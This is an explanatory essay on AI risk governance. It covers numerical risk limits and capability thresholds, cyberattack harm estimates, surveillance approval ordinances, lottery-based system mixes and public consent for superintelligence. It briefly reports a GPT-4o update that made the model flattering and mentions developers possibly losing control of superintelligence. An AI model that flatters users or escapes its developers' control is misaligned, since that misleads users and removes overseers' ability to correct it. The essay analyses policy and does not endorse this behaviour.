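| Severity | Possible effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
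| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Demonstrating the catastrophic limit directly would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, according to the rule of three, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. If the main part fails once in a million flight hours, and its backup is broken undetected 1/1,000 of the time, both are out of action together about once in a billion flight hours.

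Multiplying the failure probabilities of a main part and its backup is valid only if the failures are independent, which they are not if one fire can destroy both. The FAA therefore requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely.

The FAA combines its numerical risk limit with management standards. For complex software, it relies partly on the quality of the manufacturer's process, because engineers cannot test every state of a highly integrated system. The manufacturer may use "development assurance", a disciplined way of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the process must be. The FAA does not ask for the probability of pilot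 or mechanic error, because it considers such estimates infeasible.

Regulators could set workable numerical limits for aviation and nuclear power because they could define the accident they wanted to prevent, count exposure in flight hours or reactor-years, and estimate how often many of the parts fail. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of a flight hour, because the risk in an hour of use depends on whether the model is suggesting recipes or attacking a hospital's network. Numerical limits are easier to apply to driverless cars, since regulators can count miles and crashes.

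### Risk limits as a guide to capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for giving numbers a limited role at first. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might state that releasing a model may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the limit, and adds safeguards until the estimate is low enough.

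Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for frontier AI are too unreliable for that. There are few past incidents to learn from. Developers know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. They recommend that a company:

1. decide how much risk is acceptable;
2. model how a capability could lead to harm;
3. find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down;
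4. use that level as its capability threshold, and rely mainly on tests of ability when it decides on a release.

If an estimate is too poor to decide a release, it is also a poor basis for a threshold that will decide many releases. But a company sets thresholds less often, and can do so before it has a finished model and pressure from its sales department to release it. Outsiders also have time to criticise the assumptions. Koessler and colleagues accept that in either use the estimate should be only one consideration, alongside expert judgement and principles such as having more than one layer of defence. They would give it more weight if estimates improve.

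A regulator can also use two limits. In British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this middle rule vague and say it can encourage too much caution. For AI, having two limits would at least avoid treating a model just above a very uncertain line completely differently from one just below it.

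Other industries have no standard risk limit to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. Disagreements about engineering don't fully explain this 100,000-fold difference between regulators.

### Putting a price on a hacking model

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate the kind of estimate that Koessler and colleagues had called for. They wanted minimum thresholds that every frontier company would share, and began with cyberattacks. For each type of attack,

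expected yearly harm = N × P × h

with N attempts a year, a success probability P and an average harm h per success. The model's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that a very capable model adds 10 percent, or 5,000. If 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed at a cost of $4 million each, the added harm is

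5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 percent comes from a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Real companies may be harder targets, but the calculation also leaves out any benefit to existing attackers. If the model raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from the assumed 50 percent to 60 percent, it would add another $20 billion.

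They then multiply the harm under public access by a factor for the release condition:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

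The multiplier for vetted customers depends on the attacker, since an amateur is unlikely to pass an identity check but a foreign intelligence service might pose as a legitimate customer.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that, to keep the added harm under $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. Dividing $1 billion by 0.015 shows what this implies: about $67 billion of added harm a year under public access. (The unrounded total is the $67.9 billion in the table.)

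### How far to trust the $67 billion

Nearly all the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they say repeatedly. The main outside figure is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among ten types of attack, choosing figures that added up to it. Across that range, the 1.5 percent target could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 percent. The multipliers have no published source. If the multipliers for vetted customers are too low by a factor of a little over three, release to those customers also exceeds $1 billion.

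The cybercrime risk from public access stays above the limit across the whole range, and Anterola and colleagues limit their firm conclusions to that result. The result still depends on how many extra attacks they assume, and it leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from simple, high-volume attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

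The calculation also depends surprisingly little on the ability the researchers propose to test. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still be assigned $49.9 billion of added harm, because most of the total comes from simple fraud and intrusions. Applied literally, the $1 billion limit would rule out public release of much weaker models too. Anterola and colleagues say their test-based trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That is sensible, but it means the calculation gives the trigger little support.

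The $1 billion limit also comes from California's SB 53, which concerns damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion estimate is a yearly total. About 6.8 million frauds costing $10,000 each would reach that total without a single catastrophe. Comparing the two figures could also lead to a more dangerous mistake, because a model that created a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster would add only $0.5 billion of expected yearly harm and would pass the $1 billion limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the statutory figure as a rough reference. A rule would need one limit for the yearly total and another for the probability of a very large incident.

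### A trigger that depends on the number of trials

The lowest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose uses the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps. A model needs stronger safeguards if the lower confidence bound on its rate of complete success is above zero. That sounds like a demanding statistical standard, but any success at all satisfies it. With one success in ten trials, the standard 95 percent interval starts at about 0.25 percent, which is above zero. With no successes, it starts at zero. So the rule means "at least one success", and a model with a true success rate p sets it off in n independent trials with probability

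1 − (1 − p)^n

| True success rate | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would pass a ten-trial test more often than not, because it would usually fail all ten trials. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of trials in advance, so that they can't stop when the results suit them, but do not propose a number. A company that chose ten trials would face a much easier test than one that chose 100. Testers must also fix how much computing the model may use, because success rates were still rising at the largest computing budget tried.

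The evidence for drawing the line at zero has a similar weakness. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5 percent for two earlier Claude models that had no successes in 10 and 15 trials. By the usual 95 percent upper bound, those results rule out only rates above about 26 and 18 percent, respectively. Mythos Preview was probably a real advance, since the earlier models completed fewer steps on average, but their true success rates may not have been zero.

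A safer rule would put the burden of proof on the developer. For example, a model could avoid the extra safeguards only if testers showed with 95 percent confidence that its success rate was below 5 percent. That would take 59 trials without a success. The developer would then have a reason to run more trials instead of fewer.

### Biology and the speed of research

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical risk limit for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record for checking estimates of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many would die. Existing tests cover only part of the problem, have become too easy for current models, or lack independent validation. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts, one model scored 1.82 times the baseline and a later one 1.97 times, against a warning level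 of 2. Without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether the second model was more dangerous or how close either came to the warning level.

They decline to guess a number, and specify which expert estimates researchers would need to collect first. Until those estimates exist, a regulator cannot use an expected-harm limit for one of the dangers that most worry frontier companies.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed limit is on the rate of progress rather than on harm. A company would cross it if its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the earlier rate would put a company 12 months ahead of the trend, as would a year at double the rate. The rate measured for Mythos Preview was 2.66 times the earlier trend, well below the limit.

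The proposed limit is a minimum that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all accept, so it is also the least demanding reading of their policies. A company could avoid it by delaying a model's release, because the calculation uses the release date if the completion date is not public. Anterola and colleagues recognise this and suggest that outside auditors may have to examine models before release.

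### What a number makes possible

A shared numerical trigger lets people compare companies. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 trials, and OpenAI classed the model as "High" and added safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber abilities. Under the shared trigger, both companies would have had to apply stronger safeguards. An outside laboratory could repeat the test without deciding what either company meant by "severe".

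Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it has is acceptable. It also lets engineers choose the cheapest safeguard that works, whereas a rule that requires a particular filter may stay in force after the filter stops being useful.

Setting numerical limits also forces people to state value judgements that they would otherwise make implicitly. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. Because the figures were explicit, a cancer patient could see the ratio and might reasonably object to it. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies already make such judgements whenever they release a model.

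### What a number leaves out

A numerical limit covers only hazards that someone has thought of and can include in the calculation. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, so no pass mark, however strict, would have stopped that update. Nuclear regulators knew about sabotage but could not include it in their calculation.

Precise figures can also hide how uncertain they are. Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the probability that an AI-assisted attack on a company network succeeds. A simulated attack gives 60 percent, while multiplying assumed probabilities for each stage gives 8.4 percent. Using the lower figure reduces the $12 billion estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies to $1.7 billion. They acknowledge that they have not resolved this disagreement, but a politician who quoted "$67.9 billion" would probably not mention it.

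A company whose product depends on a risk estimate has a reason to keep that estimate low. It can choose optimistic assumptions, run few trials or define the harm narrowly. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outsiders and giving different assessors different steps of the risk calculation, so that no single assessor can easily steer the total. These measures would help against deliberate bias, but not against a mistaken belief about attackers that all the assessors shared.

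These are good arguments against letting every estimate decide a release, but they are weaker when the estimate is far from the limit. A possible tenfold error hardly matters if the estimate is a thousand times below the limit, but it makes an estimate at half the limit too uncertain to decide the release.

### What management standards add

A management standard can deal with hazards that nobody can yet measure. Duties such as investigating complaints and protecting employees who report problems still apply when a model gains an ability that last year's tests did not cover. A numerical limit on the risk of cyberattacks could not account for such an ability until somebody designed a test for it.

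Good procedures can still lead to a bad decision. For example, a hospital might pass a management audit while using a triage tool that misses 1 urgent patient in 50. Saparning (2026) points out in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that conformity with a procedural standard does not determine whether a particular system may run in a particular place.

Standards also define "risk" differently. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a standard for any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the broader ISO 31000 definition, a firm may spend much of its risk meeting on lawsuits and bad publicity. Existing AI management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, were also written mainly for systems with narrow uses. A hospital can list the ways a triage tool might fail much more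 completely than a frontier developer can list everything customers might do with its model.

A standard that lets each company adapt its controls to new evidence also lets it relax them, and without a fixed limit, outsiders may struggle to tell which a company has done.

### A combined rule

Saparning proposes one way to combine the two approaches. The assessor would first check that the developer had supplied all the required evidence, then score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system would have to reach the minimum score on every one, so a high risk score would have to mean that the system is safe. Requiring separate minimums is a good idea because excellent records could not make up for a dangerous product. But no one has a validated way to score alignment from 0 to 100, so the scores would have the same false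 precision as a bad risk estimate.

Aviation suggests a more modest version, with three conditions that a product must all meet:

1. Where testers can count failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate must be below a published limit.
2. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the developer thinks it is.
3. The developer and deployer must follow procedures for finding and correcting problems, with stricter procedures for worse possible harms.

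The hospital's triage tool would have to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients, perhaps with separate limits for particular groups. A nurse would check on everyone the tool marked as able to wait, so that one software error could not leave a heart attack untreated for hours. The hospital would repeat the test after updates and switch the tool off if misses exceeded the limit.

The regulator would base its decision on a frontier model's estimated expected harm only if the whole plausible range of the estimate fell on one side of the limit. If the range crossed the limit, the developer could release the model to vetted customers while collecting better evidence. For the risk of biological weapons, where no credible estimate exists, the regulator would rely on capability thresholds, at least two safeguards that do not fail for the same reason, and outside review before release. It would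 replace these requirements with a numerical limit if researchers found a way to estimate the risk.

This rule would keep more products off the market, including some good ones, than either approach alone. A hospital with few urgent patients might wait years to collect the roughly 3,000 cases it needs, and would have to pool its records with other hospitals. The two-limit system from British nuclear regulation could reduce the problem by allowing a developer that had already adopted every reasonable safeguard to release a product whose risk falls between the two limits.

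Someone would still have to choose the limits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so, and suggest that regulators consult the public first, as the NRC did.

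## How much say affected people have

Several American cities give the public more say over police surveillance than most regulators give it over AI. In these cities, the police may not use a new surveillance technology until elected representatives approve it at a public meeting. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) reports that 25 places had passed some version of this rule by 2021. The rules cover tools such as gunshot detectors, crime-prediction software and licence plate readers, which photograph passing cars and record the time and place.

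### From impact report to council vote

Oakland, California, created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Residents had learned that a surveillance project meant only for the port and airport would reach further, according to GovTech. The commission, made up of nine volunteers, spent 18 months developing an ordinance, and the city council approved it unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out four main steps:

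1. **Impact report.** City staff describe how the technology works, what it costs, how it could affect civil rights and how it has performed elsewhere. They also list the alternatives they considered and explain why each is inadequate.
2. **Use policy.** Staff write legally enforceable rules on who may use the technology, for what purpose, how long they may keep the data and with whom they may share it.
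3. **Commission review.** The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff may go to the council without one.
4. **Council vote.** After a public hearing, the council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

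The last finding makes the council consider whether the city needs the technology at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised the same question about the welfare model, but the project could continue without an answer. Oakland's ordinance sets no numerical limit, however, so two councils could read the same report on a licence plate reader's errors and reach opposite decisions.

The police must report on each approved technology every year, and the council then decides again whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Anyone can sue the city over a violation, and a person the city has unlawfully surveilled can recover at least $1,000. The ordinance bans face recognition and predictive policing outright.

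San Diego adopted a similar system after a dispute over streetlight cameras. The city agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on lights with cameras, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). It said the 3,000 lights would save energy and improve traffic and parking, but the police also used the footage to investigate crimes. After a backlash, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020 until the city had an ordinance, Cities Today reports. San Diego now requires impact reports, use policies, community meetings and review by a Privacy Advisory Board, according to NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers.

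San Diego's council voted 7 to 0 on 16 November 2026 to stop working with Flock, which supplies licence plate readers (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). Other California cities have done the same, and San Francisco's contract comes up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, 2026, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock*).

### How often cities refuse

In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, Fidler (2020) examined the first 14 local surveillance laws. Seven places were actively overseeing surveillance and four were not. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville. Oversight had gone furthest in Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, which had made agencies revise some of their use policies.

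Outright refusals seem to be rare. By September 2021 Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none, and Berkeley's reviewers had approved all four that came before them. Seattle's advisory group wanted the police to delete licence plate data after 45 days instead of 90. The council kept the 90-day period, but the final policy limited searches of the data to specific criminal investigations.

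Some proposals never reach a vote. In Somerville, Massachusetts, the police withdrew two requests after councillors objected, according to *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a page from the campaign group Restore the Fourth. In Oakland, backers withdrew a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown when the commission would not support it, and the money went to street lighting. The commission also found a crime-prediction function in software it was reviewing, which led to the city's ban on predictive policing.

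A count of rejections would miss all of these, as well as any technology the police never requested because they expected the request to be rejected. A city with no rejections may therefore have either a very weak review or a very effective one. Records of withdrawn and amended requests would help distinguish the two.

The commission's advice can also fail to stop a technology. In early 2021 it recommended a two-year ban on licence plate readers, because the police had not carried out audits or delivered annual reports. In December 2025 the council voted 7 to 1 to continue using a network of nearly 300 cameras. The city had still not signed the contract by August 2026, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026).

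### Ways around the vote

One way police departments can avoid review is to withhold information. A 2021 lawsuit accused Oakland's police and city attorney of refusing to give the commission documents it had requested, and the commission's volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue the requests.

Police can also keep using old tools while the review drags on. San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019, but by early 2022 only two of the 44 police technologies on its list had an approved policy. The city's police also used private businesses' cameras to avoid needing approval, according to Restore the Fourth.

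Exemptions create more gaps. Gizmodo reports that San Diego's police won an exemption for city employees working on behalf of federal agencies such as the FBI. Detroit's ordinance has an exception for emergencies and lets the police define what counts as an emergency. Sellers can also require secrecy agreements, and Fidler found that only three of the 14 places banned them.

Oakland's ordinance closes some of these gaps. If the police acquire a tool in an emergency, they must normally return it within seven days unless the council approves it. If the commission misses its deadline on a tool already in use, and the council does not approve the tool within four meetings, the city must stop using it. This gives the police a reason to want a quick review, whereas in San Francisco they benefited from a slow one.

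### San Francisco's armed robots

A California law requires elected bodies to approve police policies on military equipment. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police kill people with remote-controlled robots carrying explosives in extreme cases, such as a mass shooting. On 6 December, after a week of protests, the board barred the police from using robots for deadly force for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

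The policy needed two public votes, and many residents first heard about it after the first one. Neither the robots nor the evidence about them changed that week, so a critic could say that the supervisors gave in to a crowd. But if the police chief had made the decision alone, residents might have learned of it only when a robot killed someone.

### Knowledge and expertise

One reason to give affected people a say is that they know about harms developers miss. A delivery driver can explain what happens when a camera misreads a number plate and armed officers stop the van. An engineer may know how often the camera makes mistakes but not how those mistakes affect the driver.

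The usual objection to giving affected people a say is that ordinary people lack the expertise to judge a technical system. Seattle's approved policy for police licence plate readers was 353 pages long. One member of the city's advisory group said the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp" without the specialist from a civil liberties organisation who helped interpret the reports.

The need for technical expertise is a good reason to pay for independent technical staff, but a weaker reason to leave residents out, because the work can be divided. Engineers can estimate how often a license plate camera misreads plates, and residents can help decide how many wrongful stops are worth one recovered car.

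### Risk, delay and vetoes

Affected people also bear the risk. A driver cannot opt out of the licence plate reader on their street the way a patient can refuse to join a medical trial, so a collective vote is the closest substitute for individual consent.

Opponents worry that a vote will delay useful technology, or that a small group will block it. Delay can do harm, since a licence plate reader might help find a kidnapped child. Oakland limits delay with its 90-day deadline and its emergency exception. Its commission has no veto, because the council decides by majority vote. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the mayor had a veto and used it in 2017 against the surveillance ordinance itself, according to Lawfare.

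A local vote can still disadvantage outsiders. A San Francisco ban on driverless cars, for example, would have affected visitors and future passengers. A fair process would let a city set conditions to address local problems while the state decided whether a technology could operate at all.

### Legitimacy and representation

The third argument is about legitimacy. Approving an AI system exposes some people to a risk for the benefit of others, and technical knowledge gives nobody a special right to make that choice. People who lose a fair vote may also accept the result more readily than people who had no say.

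Someone has to speak for the affected people, and those who volunteer may not be typical. In Seattle, an average of nine members of the public commented on each of 17 technologies, and the city concluded that it was mostly hearing from neighbourhoods other than those most exposed to surveillance. Race alone does not show that the commenters were unrepresentative. About 11 percent of them were Black and 48 percent white, in a city that is about 7 percent Black and 64 percent white.

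Affected people also disagree. In 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told Detroit's council that the police were using racially biased face recognition on Black residents. Councilmember James Tate replied that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that Tate's reply treated a charge of racial injustice as only one preference among others. However, crime victims are affected people too, and many in Detroit are Black.

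A city could choose residents by lottery, as courts choose jurors, pay them for their time, and select extra members from heavily surveilled neighbourhoods. This would reduce the advantage of organised groups. The elected council could still make the final decision, because voters can remove it.

### Consultation that changes nothing

Pandey and Saxena, who support participation, raise the most damaging objection. They studied 22 documents on three American cases and concluded that agencies record the comments that fit their forms and leave out demands not to use a system, a pattern they call the "legibility trap".

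Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county described six meetings as community engagement. The documents mention caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge among the people it consulted, but none of the families it scored. Presenters reassured the public that the model used only data the county already had, but this did not address the objection from families that the county was treating signs of poverty as signs of danger.

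The evidence is limited because families may have attended even if a document doesn't mention them, and the account of Detroit's council debate comes from a radio station's report rather than the official minutes. But Amsterdam followed the same pattern when it accepted advice on the model's inputs and rejected the advice to stop.

Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's greater success to four conditions: a legal power to refuse, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly review. We can't tell from one city which of these matters most. They also recommend that agencies publish the demands they receive not to deploy a system, which any agency could do without a new law. If agencies also had to reply to each demand in writing, it would be harder for them to count a meeting as consultation and ignore what people said there.

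*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes extending council approval to government algorithms in general. Under that rule, Amsterdam's elected council would have voted on the welfare model before the pilot instead of just hearing about it.

### A mix of systems that everyone accepts

Oakland's commission can only advise, but some release processes give several parties a veto. If each party rejects a different system, they may seem deadlocked. Choosing between the systems at random can sometimes break the deadlock, as Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) show in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*.

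In their model, each party gives every system a score and has a minimum score it will accept. A "lottery" sends a fixed share of cases to each system, and a party accepts the lottery if its average score is high enough:

x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₘuₘ ≥ τ

Here x is the share of cases sent to each system, u is the party's score for that system, and τ is the party's minimum.

Suppose two groups each accept a harm rate of at most 5 percent. System A harms 2 percent of group 1 and 8 percent of group 2. System B harms 6 percent of group 1 and 3 percent of group 2. Neither system is acceptable to both groups. If a share x of cases goes to A, the harm rates are:

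- Group 1: 2x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 4x, which is at most 5 when x is at least 0.25.
- Group 2: 8x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 5x, which is at most 5 when x is at most 0.4.

Any mix that sends 25 to 40 percent of cases to A therefore satisfies both groups.

| Share sent to A | Harm to group 1 | Harm to group 2 | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 3% | Group 2 |
| 25% | 5% | 4.25% | Both |
| 33.3% | 4.67% | 4.67% | Both |
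| 40% | 4.4% | 5% | Both |
| 100% | 2% | 8% | Group 1 |

The algorithm can find such a mix without access to anyone's scores. It proposes a mix, and each party only accepts or refuses. If it starts by sending every case to A, group 2 refuses. It then offers group 2 a mix with 50 percent sent to A, then 25 percent, then 37.5 percent, halving the uncertainty each time. About seven answers locate group 2's limit to within one percentage point. The algorithm then proposes a mix within that limit and finds group 1's limit if group 1 refuses.

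The algorithm can also prove that no acceptable mix exists. If both groups lowered their limit to 4.5 percent, group 1 would need at least 37.5 percent of cases to go to A, and group 2 would allow at most 30 percent. The parties could then stop negotiating, and the developer would have to improve one of the systems or offer another.

The model assumes that the parties answer truthfully, but a real group might claim a stricter limit than it has in order to get a better mix. If the deployer can identify the groups and may lawfully treat them differently, it doesn't need a lottery. It can send group 1 to A and group 2 to B, which reduces the harm rates to 2 and 3 percent.

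### The person sent to the worse system

An acceptable average can still be unfair to an individual. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and system A handles a third of the cases in each group while system B handles the rest. About 333 people in group 2 then face an 8 percent risk of harm, although their group's limit was 5 percent and B would have exposed them to only 3 percent. The mix also harms about 93 people in total, compared with 90 if B handled every case.

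The lottery's defenders can reply that everyone in group 2 had the same 4.67 percent risk before the draw. Using B alone would make group 2 safer but group 1 less safe. Drawing lots is a familiar way to share a burden when no option is good for everybody.

The answer depends on what the limit was meant to protect. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that affected people may want guarantees that average performance doesn't provide, but in their model each party judges a mix by its average. If group 2 meant its limit to ensure that no member faces a risk above 5 percent, it would reject every mix that uses A.

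An average is easier to defend when the same person uses the service many times and the harms are small, because good and bad draws tend to even out. It is much harder to defend for a single decision about someone's home or freedom. For such decisions, the deployer should at least tell people which system handled their case and let anyone who gets a bad result have the other system or a human review it. The draw must also be random, or officials could assign the worse system to the people least likely to complain.

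### What Germans weighed up about legal AI

Anyone setting an acceptable limit first needs to know which harms people care about. In June 2025 Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI system for legal advice, then go to court, where another AI system mediates their dispute without a human judge.

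Participants rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, slightly in favour of AI. The ratings varied widely between people, so the averages do not show that most people were indifferent. Of the two uses, EU law classes only mediation as high-risk.

For both uses, AI errors were the most common worry. Participants also worried that AI lacks empathy, especially in mediation. The main benefits they saw were help with documents and procedures, faster results and lower costs. Their explanations reveal several trade-offs:

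- AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but those who are bad at using it might lose to a more skilled opponent.
- It might be more neutral than a judge, but one side could mislead it with a selective account.
- It could relieve overworked courts of simple disputes, but might miss what is unusual about a particular case.

Some participants would accept AI if a human checked its work, while others thought it should never replace a judge. People who believed AI was fair were more willing to accept the risks. Participants' knowledge of AI and how often they used it made no significant difference.

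Kieslich and colleagues conclude that broad agreement is unlikely for now, and that legal AI should be available alongside human services instead of replacing them. This would let people make their own trade-offs, provided the human option stays affordable and both parties to a dispute must agree to AI mediation.

The survey covered only one moderately serious dispute, and answers about eviction or child custody might be quite different. It also had no question about how many wrong settlements would be acceptable. A regulator could use the results to decide which harms to measure, but would need another process to set limits on them.

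### Public support for superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence would make public support a condition for developing superintelligence at all. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published the statement in October 2025. The statement's signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

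The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so public opposition would keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that development would be safe and controllable.

The case for asking the public is unusually strong because nobody could opt out of the consequences of superintelligence. People who never used it could still lose their jobs to it, or be killed if its developers lost control of it. Opponents can reply that a ban also affects everyone, including patients who might die waiting for a cure that superintelligence could have found. That is a reason to give those patients a say, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for them.

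The statement does not specify how to establish public support. An opinion poll would be quick, but the answers may depend on whether the question mentions cures or extinction. A random sample of 1,000 people would also have a margin of error of about 3 points, so a result of 52 percent in favour would not establish that a majority agreed. A referendum would carry more authority, though a wealthy company could spend heavily on the campaign. A vote in parliament would be easier to organise, but people choose their representatives for many reasons besides AI.

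A citizens' assembly gives a randomly selected group time to question experts and discuss the evidence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters backed repeal in a 2018 referendum. Governments could use the same process for decisions about superintelligence. Scientists would publish their assessment of the risks, an assembly would examine it and draft the question, and the electorate would then vote.

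A country that builds superintelligence could endanger people in countries that never voted on it. An international agreement could require approval in many countries, including poorer ones that are unlikely to build such systems themselves. Governments would need to set the required majority in advance, because a developer could call 51 percent "strong" support and an opponent could demand 80. They would also have to decide whether later votes could restore the ban, though restoring it would achieve little if nobody could switch the system off.
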